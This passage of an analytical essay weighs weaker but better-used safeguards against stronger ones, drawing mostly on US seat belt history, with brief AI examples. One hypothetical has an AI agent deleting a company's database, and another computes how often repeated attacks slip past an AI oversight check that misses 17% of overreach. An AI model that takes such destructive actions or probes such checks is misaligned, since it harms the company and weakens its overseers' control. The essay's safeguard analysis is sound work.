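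Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

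## When accepting weaker protection is a mistake

The Marines' lighter plates, Auto GCAS's late recoveries and Anthropic's two-stage classifier all gave up some rated protection to fit the work better. The case for such choices can be set out in four premises:

1. The value of a safeguard is the harm it prevents in use, not the harm it could prevent.
2. People use a safeguard less when it costs them more time, effort or comfort.
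3. Nobody can get people to use the stronger safeguard more at a reasonable price.
4. Harms add up, so the safeguard that prevents more harm on average is the better one.

If all of these are true, an organisation should choose the weaker safeguard whenever it prevents more harm in use. But each of them can be false, and some of the best evidence of how comes from seat belts in the United States.

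### When protection changes behaviour

The rule for protection in use assumes that a safeguard leaves the danger unchanged, but people who feel protected may take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied safety features that the US government had required in new cars since the mid to late 1960s, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that they had not reduced deaths. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had offset the benefit to those inside.

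The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982, arguing in his theory of risk homeostasis that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches the level they are willing to accept. In his theory, the driver of a safer car goes faster or pays less attention until the risk returns to its earlier level. The choice of safeguard would then hardly matter, because only a change in the accepted level of risk could reduce deaths for long.

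The long-term fall in the US road death rate is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. At that pace, it ends at about 6% of its starting level. A defender of the theory could reply that people also came to accept less risk, but if the accepted level can fall whenever deaths do, the theory is almost impossible to test.

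Peltzman's weaker claim, that people offset some of the protection, has held up better, though later researchers mostly found a smaller effect than he did. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefits were much larger.

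The best evidence on belts comes from comparing states that passed seat belt laws at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts saved fewer lives than the government estimated, but found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended their data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5–9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. They did not rise in the main estimates but did in some alternative ones, so riskier driving may have offset a small part of the benefit.

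An offset would have to be very large to cancel the benefit to the people in the car. Seat belts reduce the risk of death in a crash by about 45% for people in front seats. By the formula used earlier for body armour, belted drivers would have to get into 82% more potentially fatal crashes (0.45 ÷ 0.55) before they were worse off.

Other safety features may have produced larger offsets. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have an obvious reason to respond to safer cars by driving faster. Maheshri and Winston cite their own earlier finding that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. With brakes, the reason may be that drivers can feel the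 difference, whereas a seat belt doesn't change how the car handles. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) includes an early argument that drivers soon learn how quickly a car with better brakes can stop and leave a smaller gap to match.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work". He says the remaining debate is about how large the response is in particular cases, and that he never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

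The premise therefore still holds if "harm prevented in use" includes the effects of any change in behaviour. Including them can change which safeguard is better. A safeguard that would prevent 50% of harm, but leads people to take 20% more risk, prevents only 40% (1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4), which is less than one that prevents 45% and doesn't change behaviour.

### When a more intrusive safeguard gets more use

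*Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004), a study Congress requested, describes a 1973 experiment with rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in ordinary cars, on about half of trips in cars with a buzzer and warning light, and on 56% of trips in cars that would not start until they buckled up. Belt use was highest with the most intrusive device, but the difference between it and the buzzer and light was not statistically significant.

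A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the device in their own car. Another study from that period found that buzzers had no detectable effect on belt use in privately owned cars. An owner who hears the buzzer every day has more reason to disable it than someone who rents a car for two days.

People compare the burden of using a safeguard with the burden of avoiding it. Designers can raise use by making avoidance harder, as long as people don't find an easy workaround. Safeguards also differ in whom they burden. A belt reminder annoys only people who haven't buckled up, while a permission prompt interrupts careful and careless users equally. The premise that use falls as the burden of compliance rises is therefore most reliable for safeguards that burden everyone who complies.

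### The car that would not start

Federal rules required belts in new cars from the late 1960s, but only 12–15% of people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, preferred devices that protect people without their having to do anything, such as airbags. These were not ready, so from January 1972 NHTSA let manufacturers fit a buzzer and light instead. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

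In August 1973 NHTSA began to require a seat belt interlock in new cars that had no automatic protection. The engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or buckled the belt. Observers in six areas, including Los Angeles and Houston, saw belts on 59% of drivers in 1974 models, compared with 28% in 1973 models with buzzers. A survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. The difference shrank as owners disconnected the interlock.

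Many people found the belts of the time clumsy and uncomfortable, no state required them to buckle up, and the interlock's sensors were unreliable. NHTSA had also done very little testing. Motorists complained to their representatives, and in October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The ban, as worded in the U.S. Code (2009), also prevented NHTSA from accepting an interlock as one way to meet a safety standard.

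Judged by belt use alone, Congress made a mistake. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45%, they prevent about 27% of deaths when 59% of people wear them, but only 13% when 28% do. However, a safeguard that the public hates may not last long enough to do much good. A milder device that adds ten percentage points to belt use in each of ten model years achieves about three times as much as an interlock that adds 31 points but lasts only one model year.

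NHTSA later gave up a safeguard, and one reason was that it expected people to bypass it. In 1981 it withdrew a rule that would have required automatic protection, because manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently. In 1983 the Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags if people would detach the belts, and that it had to explain why it had not required belts that people could not detach. He added that inertia might favour the use of even detachable belts, because an automatic belt keeps working once someone has reattached it. Four of the nine justices thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts, but agreed that it should have considered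 the alternatives.

Many arguments for weaker protection rely on evidence that people will bypass one particular design. As the ruling shows, that evidence doesn't establish that they would bypass every strong design.

### Belt laws and police enforcement

In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered the gradual introduction of automatic protection, but offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Car manufacturers lobbied hard for such laws. The states missed the target, so the requirement stayed, but by 1992 state belt laws covered 93% of Americans.

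| Date | Situation | Belt use |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Belts in new cars, no state laws | 12–15% |
| 1973 models | Buzzer and light | 28% |
| 1974 models | Interlock | 59–67% |
| 1984 | Eight-second reminder, laws just beginning | About 14% |
| 2002 | Laws in every state except New Hampshire | 75% |
| 2012 | Same, with more enforcement | 86.1% |
| 2025 | Same | 91.3% |

The figures come from different surveys, and those for 1973 and 1974 models cover only drivers of those cars. But the rise after 1984 is far too large to be explained by differences between the surveys.

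Enforcement probably contributed to it. North Carolina began its "Click It or Ticket" campaign of publicised police checks in 1993, and most states copied it. "Primary" laws let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, while "secondary" laws require them to have stopped the driver for something else. In 2002 belt use was 80% in places with primary laws and 69% elsewhere. Use was also six points higher in states where the fine and court costs came to at least $30. These comparisons could exaggerate the effect, because states that pass strict laws may already have had more willing drivers.

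The evidence that stricter enforcement saves lives is weaker than the evidence that it raises belt use. In their main estimates, Anderson and colleagues found that upgrading a secondary law to a primary one had a small and statistically insignificant additional effect on occupant deaths, but that primary laws clearly reduced deaths in states that had no belt law before.

According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), seat belt use was 91.9% in states with primary laws and 88.7% in the others. Observers counted in daylight in June, just after the national enforcement campaign, so the average for the year may be lower.

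### Timing and redesign

The seat-belt interlock failed partly because it came too early. By 2019, participants in one study found interlocks no less acceptable than reminders. Belts had become more comfortable, nearly everyone wore them, and the law required them. An organisation that wants to introduce an unpopular safeguard may do better to make it comfortable first, then require it, and add a device to enforce it only once most people comply.

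Redesign also made seat belts easier to use without reducing protection. Manufacturers replaced separate lap and shoulder belts with a single unit that fastens with one buckle. The Army's better-fitting vest was a similar improvement, and redesign of this kind should come before any decision to accept less protection.

The premise that nobody could raise belt use at a reasonable price would have looked sound in 1975, but it turned out to be false. Raising belt use took more than 40 years, though, and the government could use the police. A software company can't fine its customers, and a campaign won't help an operator whose machine has no safe set-up mode. The premise can therefore be true of a particular organisation for now, but an organisation that relies on it should set a date to check it again. Congress set no such date, and its eight-second limit on buzzers stayed in force until 2012.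 The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that number. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still prevents a safety standard from requiring an interlock.

### When averages hide the danger

In 2024 about 91% of people in front seats wore belts, but NHTSA's figures show that 39.7% of those who died in daytime crashes did not. Of every 100 people who died, about 60 were belted. Since belts prevent 45% of deaths, about 110 belted people would have died without them. Adding the 40 unbelted deaths gives 150 potentially fatal cases, and belts were in use in only 73% of them. Belts therefore prevented about 50 of 150 deaths, or 33%, while the average use of 91% would suggest 41%.

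People who never wear seat belts also speed more, drink more and crash more. Part-time users tend to buckle up on fast roads and in bad weather, when they think the risk is higher. NHTSA once estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use would save 250 lives a year, and the number rises as use increases because the remaining non-users are a more dangerous group. An organisation that measures only average use could therefore stop trying to raise it when further increases would do the most good.

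The same problem can make a weaker safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a light mask stops 70% of a harmful dust and workers wear it 95% of the time, while a heavy mask stops 95% and workers wear it 60% of the time. Emergencies take up 5% of working time but account for half the exposure. Workers take the light mask off in emergencies so they can shout to each other, but put the heavy one on because they know the job is dangerous.

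| How the exposure is spread | Light mask prevents | Heavy mask prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the working time | 66.5% | 57% |
| Half of it in emergencies | 35% | 75% |

As with earplugs taken out during the loudest minutes, the solution is to calculate how much of the danger the protection covers, rather than how much of the time it is used. But for rare emergencies, often nobody has measured when the danger occurs.

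Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Suppose an AI agent has a one in 1,000 chance each day of deleting a company's database, and a stricter safeguard would cut this to one in 10,000 but take ten minutes a day. If restoring the database from a backup takes two working days, the average loss without the stricter safeguard is about one minute a day, so the safeguard isn't worth the time. If there is no backup and losing the database would put the company out of business, the safeguard is worth ten minutes a day, because it cuts the chance of the company failing this way within 1,000 working days (about four years) from 63% to under 10%.

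Averages can still work in principle if the loss of the company is given a high enough price, but this requires estimating both that price and a very small probability, and small errors in the probability can greatly change the result. It is often easier to make the harm reversible, here with a backup, and keep the convenient safeguard.

Averages are least useful against an adversary, who can choose when and how to attack. A strong lock that staff leave open 40% of the time gives little protection against a burglar who can watch the door. A weaker check that is always on avoids that gap, but an attacker may be able to keep trying. Auto mode missed 17% of real cases of overreach. If a check missed attacks at that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have an 84% chance of getting through at least once. With a 5% miss rate, the chance would be 40%.

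Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes repeated attempts more dangerous than this calculation implies. But if the defender can shut an attacker out after the first failure, the chances fall back to 17% and 5%, and a weaker check may be good enough. An organisation that faces attackers should ask how many attempts an attacker gets before somebody notices, as well as how many attempts the safeguard stops on average.

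### When other people bear the risk

Some people who refuse to wear seat belts say belt laws infringe their freedom. They have a better case than a nurse who skips a barcode scan, because an unbelted driver mostly risks his own life, while the nurse risks the patient's.

Adding up all the harm can hide who bears it. Suppose that without belts, crashes would kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians. If everyone in the cars wears a belt, 44 of them die instead of 80. If belted drivers also have 10% more crashes, about 48 people in cars and 22 pedestrians die. The total falls from 100 to 70, but two more pedestrians die, although pedestrians gain nothing from the belts and never agreed to the extra risk. The total would stay below 100 until crashes rose by 56%, when 11 more pedestrians would die than without belts.

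One reply is that most pedestrians also travel in cars, so nearly everyone gains over a lifetime. That is reasonable for roads if the offset is small, but it doesn't work for people who live near a submarine base, because they bear the risk of a less safe warhead without a matching benefit.

Even if patients never consented to a simpler barcode check, they have good reason to prefer it if it would catch more errors than a strict one that nurses evade. They have reason to object if the simpler check saves staff time but catches fewer errors, or if the hospital could have made the strict check work by buying better scanners and wristbands. The hospital may consider that equipment too expensive, but patients, or a regulator who represents them, should have a say in that judgement. For that, the hospital has to tell them how often staff bypass the existing check.

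### A reminder that worked and one that didn't

The argument for a weaker safeguard holds under these conditions:

- Someone has measured how people use both safeguards, and the weaker one prevents at least as much harm after any change in behaviour.
- Better design or enforcement of the stronger one would cost too much for now, and someone will check this again.
- The weaker one is no worse at preventing irreversible harm, and adversaries can't exploit its gaps.
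- The people who bear the risk are no worse off, or have agreed to it.

A persistent seat belt reminder comes close to meeting them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, lent cars to 49 part-time belt users who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a seat belt. Each person drove two cars, spending a week with each. One car had an interlock that limited its speed to 15 miles per hour until the people in front buckled up. Others had a chime that lasted 100 seconds or until drivers buckled up, but they could ignore it.

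According to IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), an interlock and two chimes each raised belt use by 30–34% compared with a brief, intermittent chime. In an earlier trial, an interlock that kept the car out of gear raised use by only 16%. Automotive Fleet reports that six drivers sometimes got around it, for example by sitting on the belt.

Going unbelted risks death, which is irreversible, but on these results the interlock left about as many people unbelted as the chimes did, so it offered no extra protection to weigh against its drawbacks. It also put other road users at risk because it sometimes registered groceries as an unbelted passenger and slowed the car suddenly. Two participants felt that this had almost caused a crash. The main uncertainty is that the trials were short and used borrowed cars. People put up with devices in someone else's car that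 they would disconnect in their own, as rental drivers admitted in 1973.

The eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock in the 1970s fails the first condition. In a test with 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without any reminder, which was not a statistically significant difference. The public accepted the device, probably because it was so easy to miss. Many motorists later said they ignored the chime, couldn't hear it over the radio, or had forgotten it by the time they were backing down the driveway.

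NHTSA also had a better option within the limits Congress had set. The Phoenix researchers found that the most effective system would add a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, and sensors that drivers couldn't defeat by leaving the belt fastened. NHTSA kept the short reminder anyway. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring stronger warnings, including a front-seat alarm that lasts at least 30 seconds if the belt stays unbuckled. Manufacturers asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) postponed the deadline to September 2028, more than 53 years after the eight-second reminder became the standard.
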